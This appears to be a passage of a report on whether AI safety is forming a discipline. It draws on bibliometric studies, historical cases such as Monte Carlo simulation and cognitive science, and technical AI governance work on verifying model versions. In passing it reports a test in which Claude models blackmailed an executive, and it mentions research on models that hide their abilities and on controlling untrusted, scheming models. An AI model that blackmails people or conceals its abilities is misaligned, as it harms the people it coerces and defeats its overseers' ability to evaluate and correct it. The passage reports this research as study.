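Three other studies measured integration differently. Silva used a language model to classify papers and examined their vocabulary and evidence. In the current version of their comparison, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score the full text of each paper for how seriously it engaged with the other side. In the LessWrong post *What holds AI safety together?*, two doctoral students in social science drew co-authorship networks.

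| Study | Papers | How the papers got in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 on safety or ethics, without preprints | Keywords, then a language model | 83% of co-author pairs stay on one side |
| Silva | 6,408 on safety or ethics, without preprints | A language model with a narrow definition of safety | 9% of safety papers use any ethics vocabulary |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555 on safety or ethics, with preprints | Two conferences for ethics; earlier reviews, laboratories and individuals for safety | 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field |
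| *What holds AI safety together?* | 200 on safety | The students chose them by hand | Over 95% of authors belong to one connected network |

The first and last results can both be true, though they sound like opposites, because a single joint paper is enough to connect two clusters. The students also began with landmark papers and reading lists, so they were likely to find people who knew one another. Readers of the post wanted a much larger sample. One pointed out that fellowship programmes recruit mentors from universities, which could make universities look more central than they are.

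The students call AI safety a trading zone, meaning that universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power while staying independent. This is looser than Galison's idea, which concerns exchange between groups with different concepts. A company researcher and a professor who trained in the same department may already share all their concepts.

Silva's study is the most useful check on Roytburg and Miller, because it reclassified 4,317 of the papers they had classified. Silva defined safety as aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. Of the original ethics papers, 81 per cent stayed in ethics, but only 27 per cent of the safety papers stayed in safety. Most of the other safety papers were moved to reliability or general machine learning. Much of the gap that Roytburg and Miller measured may therefore be between ethics and ordinary machine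 learning. Researchers who make image classifiers more robust and have never written with an ethicist aren't necessarily avoiding ethics.

The size of the field depends just as much on its definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 2,328 safety papers at three large conferences from 2019 to 2026. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page counts 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation.

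Silva argues that AI safety neglects harm to Black people. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva's definitions placed most work on social bias in ethics, which partly explains these low counts, but the two fields also differed in their standards of proof. About 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated measurements and 1 per cent on studies of people, compared with 69 and 11 per cent of ethics papers. The fields differed in this way even though 97 per cent of safety papers and 66 per cent of ethics papers appeared at the same general conferences on machine learning and language.

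Only 59 papers substantially combined the concerns of both fields, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scores. These papers were much more likely than the others to deal with whose values an AI system should follow, and none dealt with resistance to attack. People checked 272 of the model's scores and agreed with them fairly well, but not closely enough to treat 59 as an exact count.

### Insularity and speed

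*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in the AI publication Transformer, describes a different separation, that of AI safety researchers at companies and non-profits from universities and peer review. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field.

Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, ignore their conferences and rediscover their methods. Other critics warn that the small, close-knit group studying deceptive AI may see what it expects to see, as some researchers did when they tried to teach apes language. David Krueger, an AI professor, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write conference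 papers, and were too busy.

Defenders of working this way mostly cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time the models have changed. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, found it much easier to recruit people he already knew to his team than to vet strangers. Online forums offer detailed criticism quickly and without a paywall, while some reviewers for computer science conferences now give the papers to ChatGPT.

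Speed is a good reason to post a result before a conference accepts it, but not to miss earlier work, since a literature search may take only an afternoon. Working with friends is easy, but it disadvantages everyone else, including lawyers and economists who want to join, because they are strangers who need vetting.

The conference studies can't confirm or refute Transformer's account, because they leave out the posts and preprints it describes. But one of Silva's counts fits it well. Only 28 safety papers in total were mainly about controlling untrusted models, deceptive scheming, tests of dangerous capabilities or biological risk. These topics feature heavily in public arguments for AI safety, so the people who study them are probably publishing elsewhere. Even so, the separation may be narrowing. By Silva's count, safety rose from 0.5 per cent of conference papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent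 in 2025.

### Testing for a shared language

Even a perfect count of joint papers would not show that their authors shared a language. A lawyer can write the section on liability and an engineer can run the experiment without either being able to explain the other's part. People who never publish together can also share a pidgin, as users of the same form for reporting AI flaws may do.

Text-based measures come closer to measuring integration, but they can also mislead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics abstracts had grown more alike over the years, and suspected that AI writing tools were part of the reason.

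It would be more convincing to test how people use the words. Suppose a lawyer and an engineer have spent a year on the hiring system from the start of this report. Each of them separately reads 20 short descriptions of other systems and decides whether each system is robust. Both say yes to ten of them, and they agree on 18 of the 20. By chance they would have agreed on about half. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

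kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. Correcting for chance agreement matters when one answer is much more common than the other. In Silva's study, two AI models agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether a paper was really about safety or ethics, but kappa was only 0.46, because most papers passed and the models would often have agreed by chance.

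For comparison, a lawyer and an engineer who have never met should judge the same 20 descriptions. If they agree on only 12 (a kappa of 0.2), the year of joint work has probably made a difference. If they agree on 18, as the collaborators did, the descriptions were too easy. Some descriptions should be cases where the two professions' usual meanings conflict, such as a system that withstands doctored CVs but fails when applicants leave half the form blank.

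The test would take about an hour per word, and it works as well for economists or philosophers as for lawyers. It is best to run it both before and after the project, because comparing the answers shows who changed their mind. If only the lawyer did, the two now share the engineer's vocabulary rather than a pidgin.

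## Telling whether a collaboration is becoming a discipline

A lawyer and an engineer who agree on which systems are "robust" share at least one word of a pidgin. A discipline needs far more, including students who can learn the shared language without first qualifying in law or engineering. A discipline usually takes decades to form, so the best evidence comes from older collaborations whose outcomes are known.

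| Case | What held the exchange together | Who trained newcomers | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation | Common procedures and urgent problems in weapons design | Weapons laboratories, then its own specialists | It spread to other sciences |
| Biochemistry | The reactions inside living cells, and medical teaching | Its own departments | Teaching posts gave it steady support |
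| Cybernetics | The idea of feedback, and a series of conferences | Mostly the parent fields | The conferences ended and the ideas dispersed |
| Cognitive science | The idea that thinking is computation | Mostly the parent fields | Its society and journal survived, with psychology dominant |
| Gravitational-wave physics | The need for telescopes to follow up signals | Physicists, some of whom learned from astronomers | It began to merge with astronomy |

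### Monte Carlo simulation

After the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, wanted to know whether a hydrogen bomb would work. They couldn't solve the equations, and no laboratory could produce a temperature of a hundred million degrees. Galison's *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone* describes the method they developed instead, which they named Monte Carlo after the casino.

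One can estimate the odds of winning at solitaire by playing many games and counting the wins. The physicists treated neutrons the same way. Suppose a neutron that hits a nucleus has a 70 per cent chance of bouncing off, a 20 per cent chance of being absorbed and a 10 per cent chance of splitting the nucleus, which releases more neutrons. The computer draws a number from 1 to 100. A number up to 70 means a bounce, 71 to 90 means absorption, and anything higher means a split. The computer then follows any surviving neutrons to their next collisions. The totals from thousands of these histories show roughly how the material behaves. The mathematician John von Neumann estimated that one simulation of the bomb would take a person about 211 years by hand.

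The computer also had to make its own random numbers. Von Neumann had it square a number and keep the middle digits. For example, 1234 squared is 1522756, or 01522756 with a zero in front, and the middle four digits are 5227. The computer squares that to get the next number, and so on. The sequence must eventually repeat, so it isn't truly random, as von Neumann acknowledged. He only needed a few thousand numbers that passed simple checks, such as whether every digit came up about equally often.

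Physicists, statisticians, engineers and industrial chemists learned these procedures, mostly without studying the deeper mathematics of randomness. A chemical engineer studying how liquids mix could discuss methods with a nuclear physicist, even though their professions were otherwise drifting apart.

Early users of Monte Carlo methods never agreed on what a simulation was. Gilbert King, an industrial chemist, thought a simulation came closer to reality than a differential equation could, because nature itself is random. Two applied mathematicians, John Hammersley and Keith Morton, called the random element "a nuisance and a necessary evil". Others argued over whether running a program counted as an experiment.

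They had more success agreeing on how to judge a result. Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation insisted that nobody should report a probability from a simulation without its uncertainty. If 10 of 1,000 simulated neutrons get through a reactor's shield, the estimate is 1 per cent, but the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, nearly a third of the estimate. Simulators therefore invented ways to reduce the error, such as sending extra neutrons towards the part of the shield where people work, then correcting the estimate for the extra neutrons.

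Research on the method itself soon produced theorems, journals and specialists. By the 1960s, in Galison's view, the pidgin had become a creole that could support a research career without being part of another field. Acceptance by other scientists may have taken longer. In *How simulations become evidence*, Record (2013) describes how the method went from a rough aid in the 1940s to regularly accepted evidence in the 1970s, and attributes this to "practices of trust" that its users developed and communicated. Physicists also argued for decades over whether a student who had "only" simulated an experiment deserved a doctorate.

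The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, paid for much of the early work. By the time the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, researchers were already using the method to study cosmic rays and reactor design, and it no longer depended on its original question. But weapons research continued, so nobody knows whether the new specialty would have survived if the Commission had suddenly stopped funding it.

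### Biochemistry

Biochemistry took longer to become independent and had no single urgent project behind it. In 1877 the German chemist Felix Hoppe-Seyler founded a journal for physiological chemistry, as the field was then called. Some physiologists objected that the subject belonged to them, and in Germany they kept control of most university posts.

In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without living cells. Many biologists had thought that only living cells could carry out fermentation, while chemists were used to studying pure compounds. Buchner's result gave both groups a new kind of question: which substances in the cell carry out each step of a reaction, and in what order. Collins and colleagues describe the resulting language as capturing the appropriate parts of both chemistry and biology.

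The German case shows that good questions weren't enough to create departments. In the United States, medical schools reforming their courses in the early twentieth century needed people to teach the chemistry of the body, so they set up departments of biochemistry. Cambridge created a chair for Frederick Gowland Hopkins in 1914, and a bequest later paid for an institute where he trained many of the next generation. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* and the *Biochemical Journal* had begun in 1905 and 1906. Medical students needed teaching every year, so the new departments had a reason to exist even when research fashions changed or a grant ended.

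### Cybernetics

In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and corrects it, and a person reaching for a pencil keeps correcting the movement of their hand.

The idea attracted an unusually wide group. Between 1946 and 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for ten conferences at which mathematicians, engineers, neurophysiologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists discussed feedback and related subjects. Von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson attended. The participants had no shared way to judge whether an analogy between, say, a thermostat and a family was correct. The engineer Claude Shannon had defined "information" as a statistical quantity that ignores a message's meaning, but others at the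 conferences wanted to discuss meaning. In 1956 Shannon warned that people were applying information theory far beyond what it had established.

Few universities created departments of cybernetics. Reading in England had one for decades, and the Soviet Union founded whole institutes of cybernetics. Heinz von Foerster's laboratory at the University of Illinois relied heavily on American military funding and closed in the 1970s, after that funding had ended and as he retired. Most people who used ideas from cybernetics had trained as engineers, biologists or psychologists and kept working in those fields.

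That attempt did not found a discipline, but it still had intellectual value, since feedback is now a basic idea in engineering and biology. The hope of finding principles that apply to every kind of system returned in the science of complex systems, but Grauwin and colleagues found no universal theory there. Shared computing routines connected the specialties, as did the idea of self-organisation, which researchers had adapted to particular subjects. People may therefore keep exchanging useful tools for a long time without forming one discipline.

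### Cognitive science

The founders of cognitive science set out to build a science with its own name, journal and society. They wanted to combine psychology, linguistics, artificial intelligence, anthropology, philosophy and neuroscience, and many of them believed that thinking is a kind of computation. The journal *Cognitive Science* began in 1977, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave the field a good deal of money.

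Four decades later, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, checked how far the plan had succeeded. They used four sets of data:

1. For the authors of more than a thousand articles in *Cognitive Science*, they recorded the departments where the authors worked.
2. They grouped journals by who cited whom in 2000, 2007 and 2014, to see which field the journal belonged with.
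3. They found out in which subjects the professors in cognitive science departments had earned their doctorates.
4. They compared what North American universities required undergraduates to study for a degree in cognitive science.

"What happened to cognitive science?" (Núñez et al., 2019) concluded that psychology had largely absorbed the field's research and that universities didn't agree on what a cognitive scientist should know. There had never been more than a handful of departments awarding doctorates in cognitive science, and most of their professors had trained in one of the founding disciplines. In a mature field such as mathematics or linguistics, professors normally hold doctorates in the field itself.

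Núñez and colleagues also applied a standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that scientists in a successful research programme protect a "hard core" of basic claims by adjusting less important ones. Cognitive scientists had instead attacked their own core claim, that cognition is computation, and had not replaced it with one that most of them accepted. Núñez and colleagues called the result a collection of enthusiastic multidisciplinary efforts, in which people from several fields work side by side, rather than one coherent interdisciplinary field.

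The article drew many replies. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, accepts that psychology has always been the most prominent discipline in the field, but objects to the analysis of citations. The method, hierarchical clustering, joins the most similar journals step by step until they form a single tree, so each journal can be on only one branch. A journal that draws equally on psychology and linguistics will probably be grouped with psychology, because most of its authors are psychologists. Schunn also interprets the results differently, noting that from 2000 to 2014 the main cognitive science journals formed an increasingly tight group and moved further from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology.

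Schunn thinks Lakatos's standard suits physics, which has had much longer to settle its foundations. Psychologists still disagree about the main cause of forgetting, one of the first things they studied, but people still consider psychology a discipline. The differences between departments may be sensible. Johns Hopkins is strong in linguistics and Central European University in neuroscience, so each can offer students something the other can't. If every department relied on neuroscience, a cut in neuroscience funding would hurt them all.

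Others questioned the goal of integration. Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary Flux and Multiple Research Traditions Within Cognitive Science*, argues that many early researchers never intended to create one integrated field. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, adds that settling on one theory early would have shut out later ideas, and Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, also defends the field's diversity. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?’*, consider the field to be thriving in research and education. According to *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, the field is alive and well but has not followed the path its founders expected.

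Schunn's objection to the clustering is good, but it doesn't affect the data on doctorates and degree courses, which need no clustering. He explains why departments specialise, which accounts for the lack of common training but doesn't refute it. In slides for a discussion of higher education, the Cognitive Science Society (2025) still listed "unidisciplinary training" as a challenge. Núñez and colleagues therefore seem right that cognitive science did not become the integrated discipline its founders had announced. But their four indicators can't show whether that did any harm, because none measures the quality of the research. Plenty of good work may have come from people who kept their original professions.

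### Gravitational-wave physics

A trading zone can also disappear because it succeeded. Physicists caused a lot of bad feeling when they named their detectors the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO). Astronomers complained that it was a physics experiment and had not observed anything. Collins and colleagues wrote in 2017 that LIGO did become an observatory after the detectors picked up real signals, and that the two communities showed the first signs of merging. They expected the two to become a single enterprise soon, which would end the trade between them.

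That did not require a new discipline. Something similar would happen in AI safety if every machine learning course taught students to test for dangerous behaviour and every engineering team did so routinely. Fewer people might then have "safety" in their job titles, and someone who counted only departments and journals would mistake this for decline.

### Signs of maturity

These cases suggest four signs that a shared field is forming. An observer can check all four without asking participants how interdisciplinary they consider their work.

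| Sign | A way to check it | What the cases show |
|---|---|---|
| People train first in the shared language | Ask the last 30 people hired what they studied first, and who taught them | Good support |
| The field has problems that neither parent would have posed | Show a year's projects to people in each parent field and ask who would have started them | Some support, but cognitive science had such problems too |
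| Common standards for judging work | Give the same ten papers to reviewers from each profession and compare their verdicts | Good support from Monte Carlo |
| Jobs and venues outlast one funder | List what would remain if the largest funder left | Supported as a sign of survival, not of integration |

The clearest difference between the cases is whether a field trained its own newcomers. Biochemistry had departments that trained biochemists, and microwave electronics had its own courses, while cybernetics and cognitive science mostly recruited people trained in other fields. This test is somewhat circular, because the ability to train newcomers is part of what defines a creole. It is still useful because training is easy to observe, and a project's leaders can't produce it just by renaming a seminar.

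New problems are harder to judge. Simulators had to reduce the random error in their answers, which theorists who solve equations exactly don't have to do, and generate random numbers, which experimenters don't have to do. But cognitive scientists also had their own problems, such as writing programs that solve puzzles the way people do, and their field did not merge. In AI safety, a new problem might be how a weak AI system can supervise a stronger one that may be hiding its abilities. Neither economists nor machine learning researchers had much reason to ask this before they began working on safety.

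Agreement on standards may matter more than agreement on theory. The simulators disagreed about whether they were doing experiments, but they could check one another's random numbers and margins of error. The people at the Macy conferences shared an inspiring idea but had no comparable check. These are only two cases, though, and simulation may have been easier to standardise than the study of how minds and societies behave.

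Cognitive science shows that a collaboration can have lasting jobs and venues without becoming a discipline. Its society and journal have survived for over forty years, long after the Sloan Foundation's early funding ended. They gave people from different fields somewhere to meet, but did not turn them into members of one profession. Anyone who judged AI safety by its conferences and job openings could therefore mistake it for a discipline.

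### Signs of shallowness

The historical cases give less support than one might expect to three common reasons for distrusting a collaboration: its key words have no agreed definition, everything depends on one enthusiast, or one side always sets the task.

Undefined words are a mixed sign. Loose uses of "information" hurt cybernetics, but Monte Carlo became a creole while its users still disagreed about the meaning of "experiment". Whether people can settle a particular case is more informative. If the lawyer and the engineer can't say what result would make them call a hiring system a failure, their cooperation is probably shallow.

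Dependence on one person has better support, at least as a sign that a collaboration is fragile. *Simulation as a sustainable trading zone* (Pronskikh, 2020) describes programs that physicists use to simulate particles striking atomic nuclei. One to three people often spend decades on such a program, and much of what they know is never written down. CASCADE disappeared after its author died. Development of another popular model practically stopped when its main author left, and physicists still use the old version. Geant4, which teams around the world develop openly, keeps attracting new people who learn from those already there.

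But Pronskikh thinks closed codes like the programs that died had become creoles, the local languages of the laboratories that used them. A collaboration can therefore be deep and still end when one person resigns. Better documentation would help, though he thinks it can't replace years of working alongside the developers. A simple check is to have the most connected person take a month off, without email, and count how many questions still pass between the two groups. Pronskikh also warns that successful open codes can crowd out others and impose one way of solving problems on everybody, which would be a subversive trading zone.

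The idea that a collaboration is shallow if one side always sets the task is mostly conjecture, and if anything the cases count against it. Weapons designers supplied nearly all the early problems for Monte Carlo, and the war fixed the purpose of the radar laboratory, yet both led to creoles. It may be more worrying if one side sets every task and also learns nothing from the answers, but none of the five cases tests that directly.

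The signs outnumber the five cases, which historians chose because something interesting had happened in them. It is easy to find a pattern in so few cases when the outcomes are already known. Many failed collaborations have no written history, and some of them may also have had common standards and well-trained students. A fairer test would score a dozen new collaborations on these signs now, set the scores aside, and check in fifteen years which had become disciplines.

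### A lasting space between fields

Gil Eyal, a sociologist of expertise at Columbia University, and Anna Thieser doubt that AI safety is becoming a discipline. They call it a "space between fields", a trading zone between universities, AI companies, non-profits and governments. The abstract of their paper, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), describes the contradictions and ambiguities of this space as productive, not as signs of immaturity or deception.

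They base this on three studies. One examines technical experiments that make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible. Some look for telltale behaviour, some model a larger danger on a small scale, some prove that a danger is possible, and others put a system under stress. The test in which Claude models blackmailed an executive would be an example of proving that a danger is possible. A machine learning researcher can treat it as a result to reproduce, and a policymaker can treat it as a reason to act, even if they don't agree on how likely such behaviour is outside the test.

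In another study, Thieser and Eyal map who works with whom and find that individual researchers with mixed credentials connect the academic and commercial worlds. A professor who also has a post at an AI company, for example, can bring students to the company and the company's problems to the university.

Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025) describes the third study, Thieser and Eyal's analysis of 168 job postings from 80,000 Hours, a careers website. Employers wanted people who combined academic rigour with industrial innovation, independent thought with teamwork, and technical expertise with good communication. The work itself has tensions, because safety staff may help advance the AI whose risks they are trying to reduce, and a method that makes a model safer may also be dangerous. Thieser and Eyal call the ambiguity strategic and argue that these tensions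 define AI safety and are not temporary.

A vague purpose can help people cooperate. If every partner first had to agree on whether AI companies should exist, a university and a company might never run an experiment together. Cognitive science has remained between its parent fields for decades, which makes it a good precedent for a lasting space between disciplines. If Thieser and Eyal are right, a funder who tried to turn AI safety into a discipline too soon might drive away the people whose mixed careers hold it together.

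The job postings are weaker evidence than they may seem. Employers in established professions also ask for independent people who work well in teams, so these postings should be compared with 168 from a field such as accounting or civil engineering. The postings also came from one website, whose staff choose which jobs to list. More importantly, postings from a single period can't show whether a field is at an early stage or will stay as it is. Postings for Monte Carlo specialists in 1950 might have looked just as confused, yet within about fifteen years those specialists had their own journals.

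Ambiguity can also do harm, which may fall on people who don't benefit from it. The company selling the "red-teamed" chatbot gained from the term's two meanings, while the hospital went without a test it needed. One could check whether ambiguity is productive by comparing joint projects that defined their main terms and tests at the start with similar projects that left them open. If the projects with definitions kept as many partners and produced more work that both sides used, that would be evidence against Thieser and Eyal's view.

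Someone could also test their claim that the space will last by collecting the same kind of job postings in 2036. If most listed one recognised qualification, such as a degree in testing AI models, and employers no longer valued experience in several sectors, the boundaries would have settled after all. They would also have settled if people who had trained in AI safety from the beginning wrote most of its papers and mainly hired one another. If companies took over the work and stopped sharing it with universities, the space between fields would have closed without a new discipline forming.

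Thieser and Eyal could answer that any part of AI safety that settles down has left the space. Model evaluation, for example, might become a profession with its own exams while the rest of the field stayed as mixed as before. That could well happen, but if every such departure counted as consistent with their view, nothing could count against it. They would need to name in advance the parts of AI safety they expect to remain unsettled.

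## Technical AI governance as a test case

If parts of AI safety are becoming distinct disciplines while the rest remains a mix of fields, technical AI governance is a good part to examine. It has a name, a definition, a list of problems and its own workshops, all recent enough that researchers can watch whether a discipline forms.

### A definition and a grid

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and 31 co-authors (2024, revised 2025) define technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. They searched two academic databases for work on technical AI governance or regulation and found no matching titles or abstracts, so they had to assemble the field from research done under other names. They sorted this research by six "capacities", things that people governing AI need to be able to do.

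| Capacity | What it means | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems and their effects | Measuring how thorough an evaluation is |
| Access | Letting outsiders examine systems and data | Studying users' conversations without revealing who they are |
| Verification | Checking claims about a system | Proving that a model did or didn't learn from a given dataset |
| Security | Protecting systems from theft and tampering | Preventing the theft of a model |
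| Operationalization | Turning laws and principles into technical procedures | Translating policy goals into requirements |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI develops and spreads | Collecting reports of incidents that never reach the press |

Each of the first four capacities applies to four targets: data, compute (the hardware that AI runs on), models and deployment. Verification, for example, can mean proving what data trained a model, where a chip is, that a model has the design its developer claims, or that the version in use is the one an auditor tested. Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring span all four targets.

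Reuel and colleagues restrict "technical" to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. They treat law, politics, economics and philosophy as part of AI governance in general, but not of technical AI governance. This makes the field easier to define but weakens any claim that it is building a shared language between professions. Cryptographers and chip designers may come to share one, but the definition excludes lawyers. The paper's guide for readers matches problems to seven backgrounds, from machine learning theory to hardware engineering, none of them in law or social science. The guide lists even the task of translating policy goals into regulatory requirements only under applied machine learning.

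The paper concludes that many of the problems need lawyers, political scientists, ethicists and economists as well as engineers. But it values technical work as a tool for governance, which sounds like the service mode, although an engineer who notices a new danger can also prompt a new rule. A shared language between professions would therefore have to form at the edge of the field, where engineers prove something that people outside it need to know.

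### Which model answered?

One such problem is showing that the model people are using is the version somebody audited. Suppose a hospital's chatbot runs on a model rented from an AI company over the internet, and a regulator tests the model and approves the chatbot in March. In June the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The regulator needs to know whether the March approval still applied, but the company may have changed the model without changing its name.

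In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. The company reversed the change within four days, but the model was called GPT-4o throughout (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*). The European Commission opened proceedings after reports in December 2025 that xAI's Grok could produce sexualised images of minors. It remains unclear which version had made the images and which was supposed to fix the problem. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found that a Claude model had changed while the service kept returning the same model name. It also points out that EU law requires a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model to monitor the system throughout its life, but sets no notice period for changes to that model.

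A lawyer would ask a slightly different question, which is whether an updated system is still legally the same one. The EU AI Act requires people to make this judgment repeatedly for high-risk systems, and a system that has legally become new needs a new assessment, according to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026). An engineer can prove that correcting a spelling mistake in the chatbot's hidden instructions changes the system, but few lawyers would call the result a new system. A lawyer may, however, want a new assessment if the hospital connects the model to its prescription records, even though the engineer can prove that the model is unchanged.

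### What an engineer can prove

Engineers have several ways to identify a model, and each proves something different.

| Method | What it can show | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Version label | Which model the company says it used | The company's word |
| Content hash (a short code calculated from a file) | Whether two files are identical | A host that identifies its models this way |
| Attestation | Which exact configuration produced an answer | Special hardware and the company's cooperation |
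| Behavioural fingerprint | Whether the model has probably changed | Many test questions that the company doesn't recognise |
| Exact re-run | Whether the declared model and software give the same output again | Detailed records of how the company arranged its machines |

Attestation comes closest to what the regulator wants. Reuel and colleagues describe how it might work:

1. The company loads the model, together with its filters and other software, into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that can report exactly what it is running.
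2. An auditor tests the system there.
3. The hardware issues a certificate for what the auditor tested, which goes into a public register.
4. The hospital receives a certificate with every answer and compares it with the register. If the two don't match, something has changed since the audit.

This would settle whether the June chatbot was the same as the March one, but not whether its advice was safe. It also needs a lot of extra computation, and companies change models more often than auditors can test them. Ristea and Mavroudis add that it gives no protection against a company that controls the whole attestation system.

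They also tested the most detailed label then available, a code that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the set-up that produced it. Over two months in 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings to six model names and collected 69,600 codes. Four of the names included a date and were supposed to refer to fixed versions. Each of these four returned at least 37 different codes, and one undated name returned 223. No single code came with more than 18.8 per cent of the answers under any name.

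That rules the code out as proof of identity, but it doesn't show that the models behaved differently. OpenAI has never fully explained what the code means, and it may change when a request reaches different hardware, so a regulator who required a new audit for every new code would have to keep repeating audits.

Outsiders can instead ask a model test questions and compare its answers with earlier ones. One such fingerprinting method needs only eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95 per cent accuracy. Small changes within one version are harder to detect. A company that recognises the questions can also train the new version to answer them as the old one did, so this kind of fingerprinting is better at detecting carelessness than fraud.

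*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that offer their own models online and finds that none gives outsiders a way to verify that the version they are using is the one the company evaluated. All nine label their versions and seven publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the exact version it evaluated. DeepSeek kept one model name through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Six of the companies also have terms of service that forbid or might discourage independent testing. Only one author did the scoring, though the other audited the evidence for it.

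### Two candidate terms

Abraham and Bucknall call the missing link a "chain of custody". Lawyers use the phrase for the record of who has handled a piece of evidence, and an engineer can treat it as a series of identifiers to match. They also define a "silent update" as a change that is not publicly disclosed and materially affects how a system behaves towards its users. This may be the more useful term, since a regulator could ban silent updates and an engineer could look for them.

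Neither term is settled, and so far the vocabulary is a jargon with competing words for the same thing. Abraham and Bucknall score companies using a stricter definition, under which an update is silent unless the company links it to a named version and a date. A company that announced "small improvements this month" might pass the first definition but would fail the second. Ristea and Mavroudis instead write of "referential stability", and *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes "route receipts", which would record both the path a question took through a company's systems and the model that answered it.

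"Materially" is also as vague as legal phrases such as "substantial modification", which Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing with measurable triggers. The company would have to publicly log any change to the chatbot's hidden instructions within a fixed time. It would have to update its documentation if the answers to a large set of standard prompts shifted beyond a threshold, and evaluate the model again in full if the model gained a dangerous new ability. These rules could become a small pidgin, because each joins something an engineer can measure to something a regulator can demand. However, the thresholds are only illustrations, and companies could learn to keep the standard answers steady while other answers drifted.

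### Workshops, teams and money

The first workshop on technical AI governance took place at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver in July 2025, and the second at the same conference in Seoul a year later. A party after the first workshop drew 225 people, according to TAIG @ ICML's *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (2025), though it was open to anyone interested. By comparison, ICML reports that a 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability had over 600 attendees. Attendance at the Technical Innovations for AI Policy conference in Washington, aimed more at policymakers, grew from over 150 in 2025 to over 200 in 2026.

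Some organisations now have teams dedicated to technical AI governance. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented six papers in Seoul and won the best paper prize, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Lisa Soder, who helped organise both ICML workshops, is acting head of technical AI governance at the European think tank interface.

The same few people run much of this. Four of the eight organisers listed for ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025) had co-written the defining paper: Soder, Reuel, Bucknall and Robert Trager. Reuel, Bucknall and another co-author, Stephen Casper, gave three of the eight main talks in Washington in 2026. Bucknall's talk was about proving model versions, the subject of *Silent Updates*. But the presenters are a wider group. Only four of the 27 presentations listed for the 2025 workshop had a co-author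 of the defining paper among the presenters.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $12,545 for that workshop to encourage discussion between machine learning researchers and policy experts, according to Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* (2025). In the defining paper, three authors also acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy. Others acknowledge money from Google, OpenAI and the US National Science Foundation, so the field doesn't depend on Open Philanthropy alone, but some of its other funders are companies it may help to regulate.

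### Four signs, four verdicts

Newcomers do not yet train first in the shared language. The guide in the defining paper is written for readers who already have another profession, and the paper advises funders to draw on expertise in adjacent fields. That was sensible for a new field, and cognitive science recruited the same way, but biochemists train in their field's shared language from the start.

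The field does better at posing problems that its parent disciplines would not have posed. Several of MIRI's papers are about how rival states could check that neither is secretly training a powerful model, when neither trusts the other's equipment. One describes how to detect training from a chip's power and memory use, without reading the data on it. Another proposes tapping every cable into a data centre and sending auditors hashes of the traffic, which they could later check against the original data. Machine learning researchers have little reason to work on this problem, and diplomats would not know how to. The model-version problem is less original. Programmers have identified files by their hashes for decades, and Bucknall compared the problem to forged sender addresses on the early internet, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*. The new part seems to be deciding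 which changes should end an approval.

Common standards for judging work are at an early stage. Reuel told the Washington conference that an evaluation meant to support a policy should reliably measure what the policy claim requires. OpenAI used a test called HealthBench to support the claim that GPT-5 can help people make decisions about their health, but never showed that scores on the test predict what happens to patients. An official could raise that objection as easily as an engineer. But the two professions will probably disagree about whether a paper on silent updates has solved its problem as long as they can't agree on what makes a change "material".

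It is too early to say whether the jobs and venues would outlast their main funder. The money for the first workshop would be easy to replace, but salaries would not. Soder and Wei wrote in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* that the field still lacked a consistent venue of its own. Two workshops at a conference run by others do not amount to one. According to EasyChair's *TAIG 2026* (2026), a separate workshop on "technologies for AI governance", held in Hong Kong in November 2026, used the same initials, TAIG. This could reflect wider interest, or only that nobody owns the name.

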